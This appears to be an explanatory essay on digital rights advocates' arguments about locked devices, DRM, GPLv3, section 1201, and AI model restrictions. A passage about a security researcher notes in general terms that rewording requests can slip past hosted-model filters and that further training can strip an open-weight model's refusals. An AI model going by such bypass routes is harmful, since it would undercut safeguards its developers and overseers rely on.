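# Digital rights advocates on locked-down computing and on restrictions of AI models

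## Locked devices, their opponents, and three ways AI models are restricted

Digital rights advocates are organisations and writers who campaign over what people may do with computers, software and the internet, and over who decides. The Free Software Foundation (FSF), one of the oldest of these organisations, was founded in 1985. The advocates' usual opponents have been device makers and the sellers of music, films and books. Many advocates defend owner control, the principle that whoever owns a computer should have the final say over what it runs. AI developers now impose their own restrictions. They train models to decline some requests, they set rules for their customers, and some never release a copy of the model to the public.

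### A phone that runs only approved apps

A general-purpose computer can run any program written for it, unlike a pocket calculator, which has a fixed set of functions. In a 2011 talk quoted in the Software Freedom Law Center's *Cory Doctorow at 28c3*, the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow pointed out that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the unwelcome ones. A maker who wants to keep some programs off a computer therefore has to add something that checks programs and blocks the unwanted ones.

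Lockdown is the use of technical measures by a device's maker to prevent its owner from running or changing software on it. Apple's iPhone is the plainest case. Its hardware could run any app written for it, but the kernel, the core of the operating system, requires all code to carry a digital signature made with a certificate from Apple, according to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*. To get a certificate, a developer must register with Apple and prove a real-world identity. Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS* adds that apps must pass automated and human review before they enter the App Store, and that the phone checks signatures again as it loads an app's code into memory, in case someone has altered the app since installation. An app without a signature does not start, even if the phone's owner wants to run it.

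Regulators in some places have loosened Apple's control over app distribution without ending its review of apps. In the European Union, developers may offer apps through other marketplaces or from the web, but Apple (2026) still checks each of those apps in a process it calls Notarization, a minimum review of whether the app works and whether it could seriously harm users. Apple also agreed to admit rival app stores in Brazil after an antitrust settlement (Stan, 2026).

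Google's Android has long let people install apps from anywhere, but it is now moving some way towards Apple's model. New rules require app developers to verify their identities with Google. The rules took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on 30 September 2026, and Google will begin extending them to the rest of the world in January 2027, according to *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026). Owners can still install apps from unverified developers. *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) lists the steps: switch on a setting in the developer options, authenticate, confirm that nobody is applying pressure, restart the phone, wait 24 hours, then allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely. Google presents the delay as a defence against scammers, and says the apps already registered account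 for over 99% of installs.

That makes Android less locked down than the iPhone, since a patient owner can bypass the restriction. The campaign site Keep Android Open overstates its case by saying there is "no opt-out", then listing the steps for opting out further down. Its better argument is that the bypass runs through Google Play Services, which Google can change without updating the operating system, so owners keep the bypass only as long as Google allows it.

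Lockdown overlaps with digital rights management (DRM), technology that limits what people can do with files or devices they hold. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US civil-liberties group, gives as examples an ebook that opens only on the seller's approved readers, a video game that fails when the maker's authentication servers are offline, and a smartphone that will not run the applications its buyer wants. The phone's lock controls the whole device, while the ebook's lock restricts what the buyer can do with a single file. Companies defend DRM as a way to fight copyright infringement and viruses, but EFF says there is no evidence it does either. Many countries also have anti-circumvention laws, such as section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, that forbid people to break these locks.

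### Software freedom, civil liberties, openness

Six organisations recur in these disputes, and although they often sign the same letters they do not all want the same thing.

The FSF and the Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) campaign for software freedom. Richard Stallman founded the FSF to support the GNU Project, which aimed to give users an operating system they could control. In *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, FSF executive director Kooyman and licensing manager Siewicz describe its mission as promoting "computer user freedom". Since 2006 the FSF has also run Defective by Design, a protest campaign to eliminate DRM. Software Freedom Conservancy's *What We Do* puts the right to "repair, improve and reinstall software" at the centre of the SFC's mission, and the group is best known for making companies comply with free software licences.

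EFF, founded in 1990, focuses on civil liberties. It litigates and lobbies for privacy, free expression and innovation, and has also defended free software.

The other three promote openness in different fields. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), founded in 1998, maintains the Open Source Definition, which it uses to approve software licences. It recommends open source largely for its practical benefits: better quality and reliability, lower cost, and an end to dependence on one vendor. Creative Commons provides licences that do for texts, pictures and music roughly what free licences do for programs. Creative Commons' *Who We Are* puts the number of works under these licences in the tens of billions. Mozilla, the family of organisations behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for an open internet and also builds and sells products. Open source AI is the first pillar of its plan for 2026 to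 2028, which Mozilla (2025) sums up as "doing for AI what we did for the web". Mozilla's *Guard the Open Internet* urges people to be "owners, not renters" of AI.

Groups with these different starting points agree in opposing the Android rules. CADE Project's *Civil society groups oppose Google's planned mandatory developer registration for Android* lists both the FSF and EFF as signatories of an open letter against the rules, and the SFC signed in February 2026. Their reasons differ in emphasis. In *SFC signs open letter to Keep Android Open* (2026), the SFC objects that large corporations are restricting "the control we have over our own devices". EFF focuses on how governments will use Google's new power. Apple had already removed ICEBlock, an app connected with US immigration enforcement, at least partly in response to government threats. EFF expects that anyone who gains the power to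 block apps will face demands to block those the authorities dislike, and that anyone who keeps a register of developers will face demands to hand it over. EFF adds that its argument does not depend on all the apps being safe.

The two arguments lead to the same demand for phones, but they may not in other cases. Someone who cares mainly about the owner's control will object to a lock even if no government ever takes advantage of it, while someone who cares mainly about surveillance and censorship has to ask what a given restriction prevents, and may find that it prevents surveillance. This is an inference from the two arguments, but EFF's testimony on AI, described below, supports it.

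### The four freedoms and copyleft

The most exact statement of what a user should be able to do comes from the FSF, which published its definition of free software in 1986. In its present form, as GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* sets it out, a program is free if its users have four freedoms:

- freedom 0: to run the program as they wish, for any purpose;
- freedom 1: to study how it works and change it;
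- freedom 2: to redistribute copies;
- freedom 3: to distribute their modified versions.

"Free" refers to liberty here, so a free program may cost money. The numbering starts at zero because there were only three freedoms until about 1990, when the FSF decided that the freedom to run a program also needed stating and was more basic than the rest.

Freedom 0 covers any person or organisation and any job, so a licence that rules out commercial use violates it. But it concerns only whether someone forbids or stops the user from running the program, not what the program does once it runs. The GNU Project concludes that a program that arbitrarily rejects meaningful inputs does not breach freedom 0, however useless it may be, because users who have freedoms 1 and 3 can remove the offending code and share the result. This reasoning depends on users being able to make that change.

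For that reason, freedom 1 in practice requires that users have the source code, which the GNU Project defines as the preferred form of a program for making changes, and that they can use the changed version in place of the original. If a device runs the maker's modified versions but refuses the owner's, which the GNU Project calls "tivoization" or "lockdown", freedom 1 becomes "an empty pretense". The GNU Project treats the program installed on such a device as nonfree even when its source code is free.

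A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), requires anyone who redistributes a program to pass on the same freedoms. Without copyleft, a company could improve a free program and sell the result under a licence that forbids copying. Critics of the FSF sometimes think copyleft is inconsistent because it is itself a restriction, but it restricts people only when they redistribute the program, not when they run it. A use-restricting licence, one that forbids listed uses, does restrict people when they run the program, so it conflicts with freedom 0.

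### Where the three AI restrictions act

Most of the current argument about AI concerns large language models, which analyse and produce text or computer code in answer to requests in ordinary language. Such a model consists of some fairly conventional software and a very large set of numbers, the weights, which determine how it behaves. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them a little at a time over an enormous number of examples until the output is close to what the developer wants. This makes the four freedoms harder to apply, because someone reading the weights will not find a line they could delete to change one particular behaviour. Kooyman and Siewicz observe that the parts of machine learning that are not software have no equivalent of source code, and they present the FSF's criteria for free machine learning as work in progress.

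**Refusal training** changes a model's weights. After the model has learned to produce text, its developer trains it further, typically by giving it requests it should decline and rewarding it for declining them. Every copy of the resulting weights has the tendency to refuse. Developers who run models on their own servers usually add filters, which are separate programs that inspect the model's inputs and outputs. Refusal training and filters together make up a model's safeguards.

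A **usage policy** is a set of rules, in the contract between a provider and its customers, about what people may do with a hosted model. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, and customers reach it over the internet. The rules bind the customer but do not change the model's weights, so the model may answer a request that the policy forbids or refuse one that it allows. A provider enforces the policy by watching for violations and closing accounts.

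Such limits can also restrict governments. In June 2026, Guariglia (2026), a policy analyst at EFF, told a congressional subcommittee that the Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, make its technology available for all purposes, including mass surveillance of Americans. EFF opposes that use. Guariglia asked Congress to regulate cases where the military tries to override companies' guardrails, rather than give the military the final say over a tool it pays for.

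**Weight restrictions** apply when a model is released and take three forms. A developer can withhold the weights and offer the model only as a hosted service. It can publish them under a licence that forbids certain uses, as the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) do. A government can also order developers not to publish weights, or to publish them only under certain conditions. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever its licence and whether or not its developer has disclosed the training data. The term "open-weight" therefore implies much less than "free software" does.

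### One request, sent two ways

A security researcher with an old router might ask a model to write a program that exploits a known flaw in it, so that she can test a repair. Guariglia points out that attackers and defenders both look for such flaws. An attacker could make the same request in the same words.

She first tries a hosted model. Her text goes to the provider's servers, where a filter may stop it. If it gets through, the model receives it, usually along with standing instructions from the provider that she cannot see, and may decline the request because of its refusal training. If the model does write the program, a second filter may block the answer. Even if the answer reaches her, the provider may decide that she has broken the usage policy and suspend her account. The provider can change the outcome at each of these points by adjusting the filter, retraining the model, rewriting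 the policy or granting her an exemption. She can reword the request, ask for an exemption or switch to another provider. A reworded request may get past the safeguards for a while, until the provider notices and blocks it. She cannot alter the model itself, because she never has a copy of it.

Next she downloads an open-weight model and runs it on her own computer. No company reads or filters her request, though she can install filters herself. The licence may forbid what she is doing, but to enforce it the licensor would have to find out and take her to court. The model may still refuse, because its refusal training came with the weights. With enough computing power and some skill, she can train it further on examples in which it complies, or she can download a version that somebody else has already altered. The developer cannot recall or correct her copy, so its only chance to prevent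 this was before release. If it had withheld the weights, or a government had forbidden their release, she would have had only the hosted model to ask.

The comparison with the phone fits some cases better than others. The iPhone's owner has the device but cannot run whatever she likes on it. The researcher has more control over the downloaded model, because she holds the weights and nothing stops her from running a changed version. With the hosted model, she owns neither the weights nor the computer they run on. Read literally, the principle of owner control gives the company that owns that computer the final say over it, and few people who object to locked phones would be comfortable with that conclusion.

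Digital rights advocates formed many of their principles around programs and devices, well before chatbots were widely used. A reader may infer from one of these principles that a model's refusals are wrong or acceptable, but that inference is not an organisation's position unless the organisation has applied the principle to AI. The question here is whether people who have argued for decades that owners should control their computers endorse, oppose or are divided over refusal training, usage policies and limits on the release of weights.

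## The owner's claim to control the machine

In 2002 Microsoft, Intel and other companies were planning personal computers that could prove to outsiders which software they were running. The companies called this trusted computing. Stallman called it "treacherous computing" in *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, which opens by asking who a computer should take its orders from. Later opponents of lockdown keep returning to that question.

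As Stallman described it, the plan put a device for encryption and digital signatures inside the computer and kept its keys secret from the owner. Programs could use the device to decide which other programs would run and which documents would open, following rules that they downloaded from the internet and that someone else could change at any time. Stallman expected film and record companies to use this for DRM, but his more worrying examples concern ordinary documents. In one, a boss emails a risky instruction that becomes unreadable after two weeks, and the employee who followed it can no longer show whose decision it was. In another, a reporter receives a leaked memo that will not open on her computer. In a third, a company or government dislikes something a person has written and issues a rule that stops every computer from displaying it, including the author's own.

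Users of free software can normally remove a malicious feature. Stallman feared that the new hardware would prevent this, because under some versions of the plan a computer would start only an operating system that a particular company had authorised. He did not deny that the hardware had good uses, but he thought them minor and achievable by other means.

In later postscripts, Stallman revisited his prediction. By 2015 the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the chip that brought these plans to PCs, had failed as a tool for enforcing DRM. He concluded that the chip was not dangerous and that there was no immediate reason to leave it out of a computer, though he thought the locks on phones, cars and televisions were as bad as he had expected. In 2022 he judged its successor, TPM2, much more harshly because it can support DRM. He called the threat "terrifyingly real", but the working example he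 gave was a check on Android phones.

### Remote attestation and owner override

Seth Schoen, EFF's staff technologist, viewed the same plans more favorably. *Trusted Computing* (Schoen, 2003) describes four features of the new hardware. Memory curtaining stops programs from reading or altering one another's memory. Secure input and output sends keystrokes and screen contents along a protected route so that spyware cannot record them. Sealed storage ties the key for a file to one program on one computer, so a diary stays unreadable even if a virus emails it to strangers. Schoen thought these first three features could all help a computer's owner. He objected to the fourth, remote attestation, at least as the companies had designed it.

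In remote attestation, the hardware computes a hash of the running software, a kind of fingerprint that changes whenever the software does, and puts it in a signed certificate. The owner can send the certificate to somebody else, such as her bank, which compares the hash with those it accepts before deciding whether to deal with her. The certificate does not indicate whether the software is good or bad. The owner can decline to send it, but she cannot send a false one.

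If the fingerprint does not match, the bank refuses her connection. This protects her when a virus has altered her browser, but the bank sees the same mismatch and shuts her out when she has altered it herself or picked a browser the bank dislikes. Schoen complained that the design does not distinguish between protecting the owner and protecting the computer against its owner.

Schoen pointed to real cases. Some banks at the time claimed to require Microsoft's browser, so customers with other browsers set them to identify themselves as Microsoft's. When Microsoft's MSN service briefly refused to serve other companies' browsers, their users got in the same way. The free program Samba could replace a Windows file server because Windows computers could not tell the difference. These workarounds succeeded because outsiders had no reliable way to know what software somebody was running. Schoen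 argued that this ignorance protects owners, because nobody can force a person to use a program if they cannot check whether she is using it. Supporters of the design answered that attestation was voluntary. Schoen replied that a customer will be under enormous pressure to attest if her bank, her file server and her messaging service all demand it.

Schoen's remedy was Owner Override, which would let an owner who is physically at her computer tell it to certify any configuration she likes, even a false one. A virus could not do this, so attestation would still reveal changes made behind the owner's back, while she could conceal her own changes. Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002) described an early version of the idea, after trusted computing's developers had asked how they might redesign it to serve users. Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* judged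 that Owner Override would remove most of the downside and keep most of the security. Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override* reported that the companies had so far resisted it.

Owner Override is a right to deceive, and Schoen acknowledged its drawbacks. Game companies could not use attestation to catch cheats. Projects that run calculations on volunteers' computers could not be sure that the results were genuine. "Paternalist" security policies, which protect people from their own mistakes, would stay hard to enforce. He argued that nobody would lose anything they already had, since no one could do these things reliably in 2003. That was a good argument then, but it is weaker once banks and game companies have built their services around attestation, because taking it away would remove a protection that they and some of their customers rely on.

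### Why a banned program needs a disloyal computer

Stallman and Schoen argued against a particular design. *The Coming War on General Computation* (Doctorow, 2011) extended their argument to any attempt to keep a program off people's computers, whatever the reason.

Doctorow began by explaining why sensible lawmakers get computers wrong. They have learned from many cases that they can take a feature out of a complicated product without ruining it. People may disagree about whether a ban on hands-free phones in cars is wise, for example, but a car without the phone is still a car. A computer also looks like a complicated product with features, so a request for one that cannot run a certain program sounds just as reasonable. In Doctorow's view, a computer is more like a wheel. Nobody would try to stop bank robberies by changing wheels, even though robbers drive away on them, because nobody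 knows how to make a wheel that is useful to everyone except robbers.

His technical premise is therefore that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the unwelcome ones. Even a company that sells a computer as an "appliance" for music or games has added software that blocks everything else, rather than stripping anything out.

That added software has to override the owner's commands, or she will switch it off. Doctorow used film sales to show how one restriction leads to others. A company that wants to sell a film for 24 hours encrypts the file and supplies a player that unlocks it for a day. It must then stop the buyer from saving the unlocked film and from finding the key inside the player. It must also stop anyone who does find the key from sharing the film, explaining how they did it, or publishing the key. So the company has to hide the blocking software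 from the person whose computer it runs on, and governments end up passing laws, such as section 1201, against people who look for it.

Other people can also use software with that much power over an owner. Doctorow's main example was Sony, which put hidden software on six million music CDs to stop copying. The software concealed its own files and processes by making the operating system give false reports. In *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing*, Doctorow (2012) argued that anyone who hijacks a facility for hiding things from a computer's owner can do things to the computer that she cannot discover. He also thought the ban would fail at its original purpose, because in the fight over copying, once one skilled person broke a lock, everyone else could use the result.

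Some of these steps are stronger than others. The technical premise is sound as a claim about what blocking requires, but not as a claim that blocking is impossible, since Apple has blocked unapproved apps on iPhones for years. The claim that bans will be "wholly ineffective" relies heavily on the case of copying, which is unusually hard to prevent because once one person has unlocked a film, nobody else needs to. A rule against reprogramming cars to race on public roads might still do some good even if a few owners evaded it. The likelihood of abuse by others depends a great deal on who controls the blocking software.

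Doctorow told his audience that some programs for computers and the devices attached to them would "even freak me out", and that he could see why people would listen to calls for limits. He saw the copyright industry as only the first opponent, and a fairly trivial one. He expected people with weightier worries to follow, about self-driving cars, gene sequencers, 3D printers, and radios that software can retune to air traffic control frequencies. They would all ask for the same impossible computer. His argument against giving it to them is more durable because it does not depend on their fears being silly. It is also incomplete, since he said little in the talk about what should be done instead.

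### Whose keys

These writers care about who decides which software a computer will run. None of them objects to the computer checking software before running it, which can help an owner find out whether somebody tampered with a laptop in a hotel room.

In the 2012 talk, Doctorow surprised some listeners by praising the TPM. When a computer starts, the chip can check the signature on the bootloader, the small program that loads everything else. The bootloader can then check the operating system, which can check each program. In what he called "lockdown" mode, the maker fixes the list of trusted signatures, and the computer runs only software that carries one of them. In "certainty" mode, the owner writes the list herself, and the chip reports what it finds and lets her decide. The hardware can be the same in both modes, but only certainty mode lets the owner both run what she likes and know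 what she is running.

Stallman similarly distinguished trusted computing from GPG, the GNU Project's encryption program. Somebody who decrypts a message with GPG can read it, copy it and send it on, whereas a trusted-computing program would display the message but control what the reader could do with it. The GNU Project also signs the software it distributes, so it evidently doesn't oppose signatures themselves. A January 2026 entry in the GNU Project's *Proprietary Insecurity* gives a more recent example. Windows encrypts people's disks but sends the keys to Microsoft, which cannot refuse to hand them to the FBI, so the owner is protected from thieves but cannot control who else gets access.

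Giving the owner the key to her computer protects her from the maker and from viruses, but not from someone who persuades her to use the key. It also doesn't help people who use computers that belong to someone else.

### Owners against users

Doctorow's 2012 talk is about that last problem. He supposed that the campaign against lockdown had succeeded and every owner controlled her computers. He gave two reasons for wanting this. The first was property rights, since people own what they buy. The second was human rights, because in a world full of computers, whoever can override a computer has power over the people who depend on it. As long as the owner and the user are the same person, both reasons support giving that person control.

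The owner of a computer is often not the person who uses it. An employer owns the laptop on which an employee reads an email from her doctor, and many employers install their own keys so that they can read traffic that looks encrypted to her. Parents might buy a child hearing implants with software that filters out blasphemy. A lender could lease someone artificial legs that are programmed to walk back to the depot if he misses a payment. Under the property argument, all these owners are within their rights. The 2011 talk had already described a similar case, in which a Pennsylvania school district gave students laptops with hidden surveillance software and photographed them thousands of times, including at home. If the district owned the laptops, owner control would not have helped the students.

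Schoen had faced the same question in 2003 and sided with the owner, reassuring companies that Owner Override would require the owner's credentials, so an employer could still dictate what software its staff ran on its computers. Doctorow was much less comfortable with this. He sketched a design in which a visitor to an internet café could suspend the café's operating system, start her own from a memory stick, and leave no trace when she finished. Neither she nor the café could spy on the other. But he admitted that a similar override makes little sense for a lift or a subway turnstile, and that if lenders could never repossess prosthetic legs remotely, they might not lease them to poor people. He said he did not know how to solve the problem.

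Doctorow was also less absolute about government control than he had been the year before. He still opposed rules that would let cars run only state-certified software, partly because determined people would get round them and partly because regulators would soon apply the same reasoning to PCs and phones. He called aircraft and nuclear power stations "much trickier", because regulators already inspect them so closely that another layer of control might not spread elsewhere. He did not settle the matter, but he conceded that the answer can depend on what the computer is attached to.

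### TiVo and version 3 of the GPL

Makers of locked devices often use free software, so the dispute over who controls a device extended to the terms of a free software licence, the GPL. TiVo sold digital video recorders that ran the Linux kernel, which is licensed under version 2 of the GPL, and used signature checks to keep control of their software after sale. This practice became known as tivoization, and the FSF wrote version 3 of the GPL, published on 29 June 2007, partly to stop it.

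Under GPLv3, a company that sells a consumer product containing a covered program must supply the source code and "installation information", which is whatever the buyer needs to install and run a modified version on that product. This could be a page of instructions or a cryptographic key. The modified version must not run in a crippled form merely because someone has modified it. The GNU Project's *A Quick Guide to GPLv3* stresses that companies may still use keys for other purposes. It justifies the rule on the grounds that a device that can run arbitrary software is a general-purpose computer, "and its owner should control what it does".

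The FSF accepted several exceptions to the rule. It covers products that people normally use for personal, family or household purposes, and anything made for installation in a home, but not equipment solely for businesses. The Free Software Foundation's *GPLv3 Third Discussion Draft Rationale* (2007) explains that some companies and governments had said they preferred systems outside their own control. The FSF still held that technical barriers to modification are always wrong, but it thought a narrower rule would address most of the problem, because nearly all the locked devices running GPL programs were consumer electronics, and individual buyers had little power to bargain with manufacturers. It also considered covering medical implants but decided not to, because there might be legitimate safety rules about "inexpert and reckless modifications". It planned to campaign for a change in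 those rules instead. Five years later, Doctorow wanted implant owners to have an unambiguous right to change the software.

The exemption for read-only memory rests more on principle. If a maker burns a program into a chip that nobody can rewrite, it owes the buyer no installation information. The FSF objects on ethical grounds to a maker who keeps the ability to change the program and denies it to the buyer, so it does not object to a device that nobody can change. The final licence, published by the GNU Project, also lets a network operator cut off a modified device if the modification seriously harms the network or breaks its communication rules.

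Torvalds thought the whole clause was a mistake. Torvalds (2007), in *Dual-Licensing Linux Kernel with GPL V2 and GPL V3*, argued that TiVo had taken nothing from anyone. Its customers could still copy the software, change it and run it on other hardware. They could not run it on TiVo's, but that hardware "was never under the license in the first place". He compared the clause to one that would forbid using a program to make a weapon, which would also restrict people without protecting any right the licence had promised. A day later, Torvalds (2007) added that a mobile phone maker might have to lock the software that sets the radio's power, and then it could not use GPLv3 software there even if it wanted to help. Barr, in *Torvalds versus GPLv3 DRM restrictions*, reported his different idea for fighting DRM, which was that people who make films and music could license their work on condition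 that nobody ever encrypts it.

The FSF responds to the point about hardware by arguing that the GPL has always required source code so that people could rebuild a program and use the result in place of the original. A signature check defeats that purpose as thoroughly as withholding the source would. The GNU Project's *Why Upgrade to GPLv3* also responds to the suggestion that unhappy customers can buy a different recorder. It concedes that competition might get rid of pointless annoyances, but argues that "a choice of masters isn't freedom" and that where the law requires every DVD player to have DRM, there is no unrestricted player to choose. GPLv3 allows a maker to add DRM or any other feature, but ensures that the buyer can remove it.

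The weapons comparison seems to be the weakest part of Torvalds's case. A ban on making weapons would bind everyone who runs the program, whereas the installation rule, like the rest of copyleft, binds only those who distribute it. His point about hardware is harder to dismiss, because he and the FSF want the licence to guarantee different things. Torvalds wants it to make improved code available, and TiVo owners get all of that code, but the FSF wants it to give owners control over their devices, which TiVo owners don't have.

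Linux stayed on version 2, and the dispute continues. The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) sued the television maker Vizio in California over the source code of its Linux-based sets. In December 2025 the judge ruled that version 2 does not oblige Vizio to let people reinstall modified software while keeping the televisions working properly. Torvalds (2025), in *GPLv2 affirmation*, welcomed the ruling as confirmation of what he had always said, and accused the SFC of trying to stretch the licence. In *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025), the SFC said it had never asked for such an obligation. It said a buyer who installs her own system cannot expect Vizio's proprietary TV application to keep working, just as someone who puts Linux on a Windows laptop cannot expect Microsoft Word to. But it maintains that buyers are entitled to the scripts used to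 install the software. The SFC's case page listed a trial for late 2026.

Corbet (2026), in *GPLv2 and installation requirements*, gives a fair account of both sides. He notes that even the GNU Project does not say tivoization breaks version 2, but that the SFC's complaint describes benefits, such as removing Vizio's tracking of viewers, that nobody could enjoy without a way to install changed software. He thinks the SFC may want something like the developer mode on Google's Chromebook laptops, which lets owners run their own software but disables some features. He defends Torvalds by arguing that if Linux had adopted version 3, much of the industry might have moved to another kernel and taken its support with it, and that a licence cannot give people freedom if nobody uses the kernel it covers.

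A reader who has worked on potentially dangerous products comments below the article that her employers tested them exhaustively, and that she does not believe owners who reinstall the software would do the same. Neither Torvalds nor the FSF dealt with this concern at length. She proposes dividing such devices into a locked part that handles safety and an open part that the owner can change. That would suit a robot or an X-ray machine better than a general rule for or against locking, though somebody would have to stop makers from putting advertising software in the locked part by labelling it a safety feature.

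### Printers that refuse gun parts

In 2011 Doctorow predicted that 3D printing would lead to serious complaints about general-purpose computers, mentioning files for converting AR-15 rifles to fully automatic fire. By 2026 lawmakers in several US states were asking for printers that block the printing of guns.

Schneier on Security's *3D Printer Surveillance* (2026) describes a proposal in New York's budget bill that would require every 3D printer sold or delivered in the state to scan each file for firearm parts and refuse to print any that it flagged. The Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* reports that the budget pays for an expert panel to recommend detection methods, with the software due in 2029 or later if the panel finds that it is not yet feasible. Torrone's *Washington State May Mandate 'Firearm Blueprint Detection Algorithms'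 For 3D Printers* describes two Washington State bills that also cover CNC machines, which cut parts out of metal and other materials under computer control. The bills would require manufacturers to prevent skilled users from bypassing the check. California's State Assembly had approved a similar bill, A.B. 2047, by late June 2026, according to EFF's *We Can Still Stop California’s 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026).

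EFF opposes these bills, and its technical case is close to Doctorow's. EFF's *Print Blocking Won't Work* (2026) explains that a printer carries out a long list of nozzle movements without any overall representation of the object. Software that tries to recognise a gun part from its shape will also flag toys, props, tools and repair parts that look similar. In its campaign against the California bill, EFF argues that a person determined to make a gun can disguise the design, bypass the software, or build a printer from common components. Schneier on Security sympathises with the aim but calls this the same problem as DRM. Techdirt suspects in *California's 3D Printer Law Would Criminalize Open Source* (2026) that large manufacturers also like such laws because they want to dominate the market.

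EFF's *Print Blocking is Anti-Consumer* (2026) points out that every state considering print blocking already outlaws the unlicensed production of firearms, and that someone willing to break that law will not hesitate to break another. On this view, which does not rest on a right to print guns, the law may punish what an owner does with her printer but should not make the printer monitor her. This modest version of owner control is persuasive for committed gun makers. It less clearly applies to a curious teenager who would have printed a part on an ordinary printer but would give up if the printer blocked it. EFF's claim that blocking "won't work" does not address whether there are enough such people to justify checking everyone's prints.

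GPLv3 also bears on these bills, though the argument here is inferred from the licence's text and not stated by the FSF or the SFC. If a home printer contains GPLv3 software that its maker can update, the maker must give buyers the means to install modified versions, including one with the gun check removed. A law like Washington's would require the maker to block such versions. Under the licence, a company that cannot satisfy both the GPL and its other legal duties may not distribute the program at all. The maker would therefore have to replace the GPLv3 software in its printers or stop selling them in the state. Torvalds described this kind of conflict in 2007 with his example of the phone.

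### Android phones

When Doctorow compared phones in 2012, Android was freer because its owner could tick a box and run any code she wanted. Google's new rules, which the FSF, EFF and SFC oppose, still let owners do this, but only after waiting a day.

The older texts help explain why Google's defence is hard to dismiss. Schoen's override required a person at the machine so that a virus could not use it. That requirement does not stop the scammers Google has in mind, who telephone the owner and persuade her to install the app herself. Google's delay is the kind of "paternalist" policy whose loss Schoen counted among the drawbacks of giving owners the last word. He thought the benefits of owner control outweighed such drawbacks, but a day's wait that an owner can sit out is a much smaller imposition than the lock he was arguing against.

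The stronger objection is that owners who replace their phone's software can lose access to outside services. An owner who dislikes Google's rules may be able to install a modified version of Android, such as GrapheneOS. But Google offers app developers a service called Play Integrity, which uses remote attestation to check that a phone is running an official Google version. Stallman reports that some banking apps will not run on GrapheneOS as a result, and he calls it unjust for Google to dictate what people can do based on whether they have changed their operating system. Schoen gave nearly the same example in 2003, with a bank's website instead of an app.

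### AI chips that check where they are

Governments have started to want something similar from the chips that run AI. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring a way to verify the location of exported advanced AI chips, so that officials could tell whether a buyer had smuggled them to a country under export controls. Some proposals would go further and allow chips to be disabled remotely.

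A location check is what Schoen warned about in the 2003 paper, because it exists to catch an owner who lies. Owner Override would make the check worthless, because a smuggler could tell the chip to report that it was in Texas. An advocate who applies the paper strictly therefore has to oppose the check, since no version both satisfies the government and leaves the owner in charge. This is a deduction from Schoen's reasoning about PCs, not a statement of EFF's position on AI chips.

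Other parts of the same tradition suggest more tolerance. GPLv3's limit to consumer products would exclude a chip made only for data centres. The FSF justified that limit on the grounds that ordinary buyers cannot bargain with manufacturers, which is hardly true of companies that buy chips by the thousand. Doctorow's hesitation over aircraft and reactors could extend to a small number of very powerful machines under close regulation, though he would presumably ask how long the requirement would apply only to them, since people use similar chips to play games.

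Remote disabling is more serious than a location check because it can do harm even when the owner has broken no rule. In 2006, the software for a robotic garage in Hoboken, New Jersey, locked down with cars inside during a dispute over a licence fee. According to Doctorow, the garage's owners paid the bill while insisting that they did not owe it. Anyone who could switch off a hospital's or a rival country's AI chips would have similar leverage, including someone who had stolen the key.

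## Laws against breaking digital locks, applied to AI safeguards

Congress passed section 1201, the US anti-circumvention law, in 1998. Some AI researchers worried that it also covered the safeguards on chatbots, so they asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption to test models for bias and harmful output. The Office turned them down in October 2024, mainly because it thought their testing did not break the law.

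### The ban and its exemptions

Section 1201 prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Under the statute's definitions, set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), a measure controls access if, in its ordinary operation, people have to supply information or apply a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Password checks and encryption both do this. Circumventing a measure means decrypting, bypassing, removing or otherwise disabling it without the copyright owner's authority. Someone who buys a phone does not own the copyright in its software, so she cannot give herself permission.

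Separate provisions forbid people to make or supply tools for breaking locks, including locks that prevent copying.

Congress wrote some permanent exemptions into the law, such as those for encryption research and security testing, because people can have lawful reasons for breaking a lock. It also created a review every three years, in which the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Applicants must show that what they want to do probably does not infringe copyright, and that section 1201 itself is stopping them or probably will within three years. Applicants lose if the evidence is evenly balanced. The Librarian granted two exemptions in the first review, in 2000, and the Register recommended more than two dozen in 2024.

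These exemptions allow people to break a lock, but the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021) explains that the Librarian cannot lift the bans on tools. Few people can break a lock without help. In *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that the Register of Copyrights must consult, warned that this could make exemptions "a de facto nullity".

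### Jailbreaking phones

EFF's best-known exemption shows why advocates object to the law as well as the lock. In July 2010, at EFF's request and over Apple's opposition, the Librarian allowed owners to "jailbreak" their phones, which means altering the software to run apps the phone's maker has not approved. The Register concluded that this was fair use, which permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works. A typical jailbreak changed fewer than 50 bytes out of more than eight million. She also found that Apple's objection to unapproved apps had nothing to do with its interests as a copyright owner.

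After the decision, owners no longer risked a lawsuit under section 1201 for jailbreaking their phones. Apple could still fix the flaws that jailbreaks relied on, and owners could keep looking for new ones. The exemption did not cover tablets until 2015, and people who wrote jailbreaking programs for others still risked liability under the ban on tools.

EFF has also challenged the law as a whole. In 2016 it sued the government on behalf of Matthew Green, a security researcher, and Andrew Huang, a hardware designer, arguing that section 1201 violates the right to free speech. An appeals court rejected the broad form of that challenge in August 2024.

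Version 3 of the FSF's GPL lets a company distribute GPLv3 programs with DRM in them, but the company gives up any legal power to stop people from circumventing the DRM by exercising their rights under the licence.

### The request to test AI models

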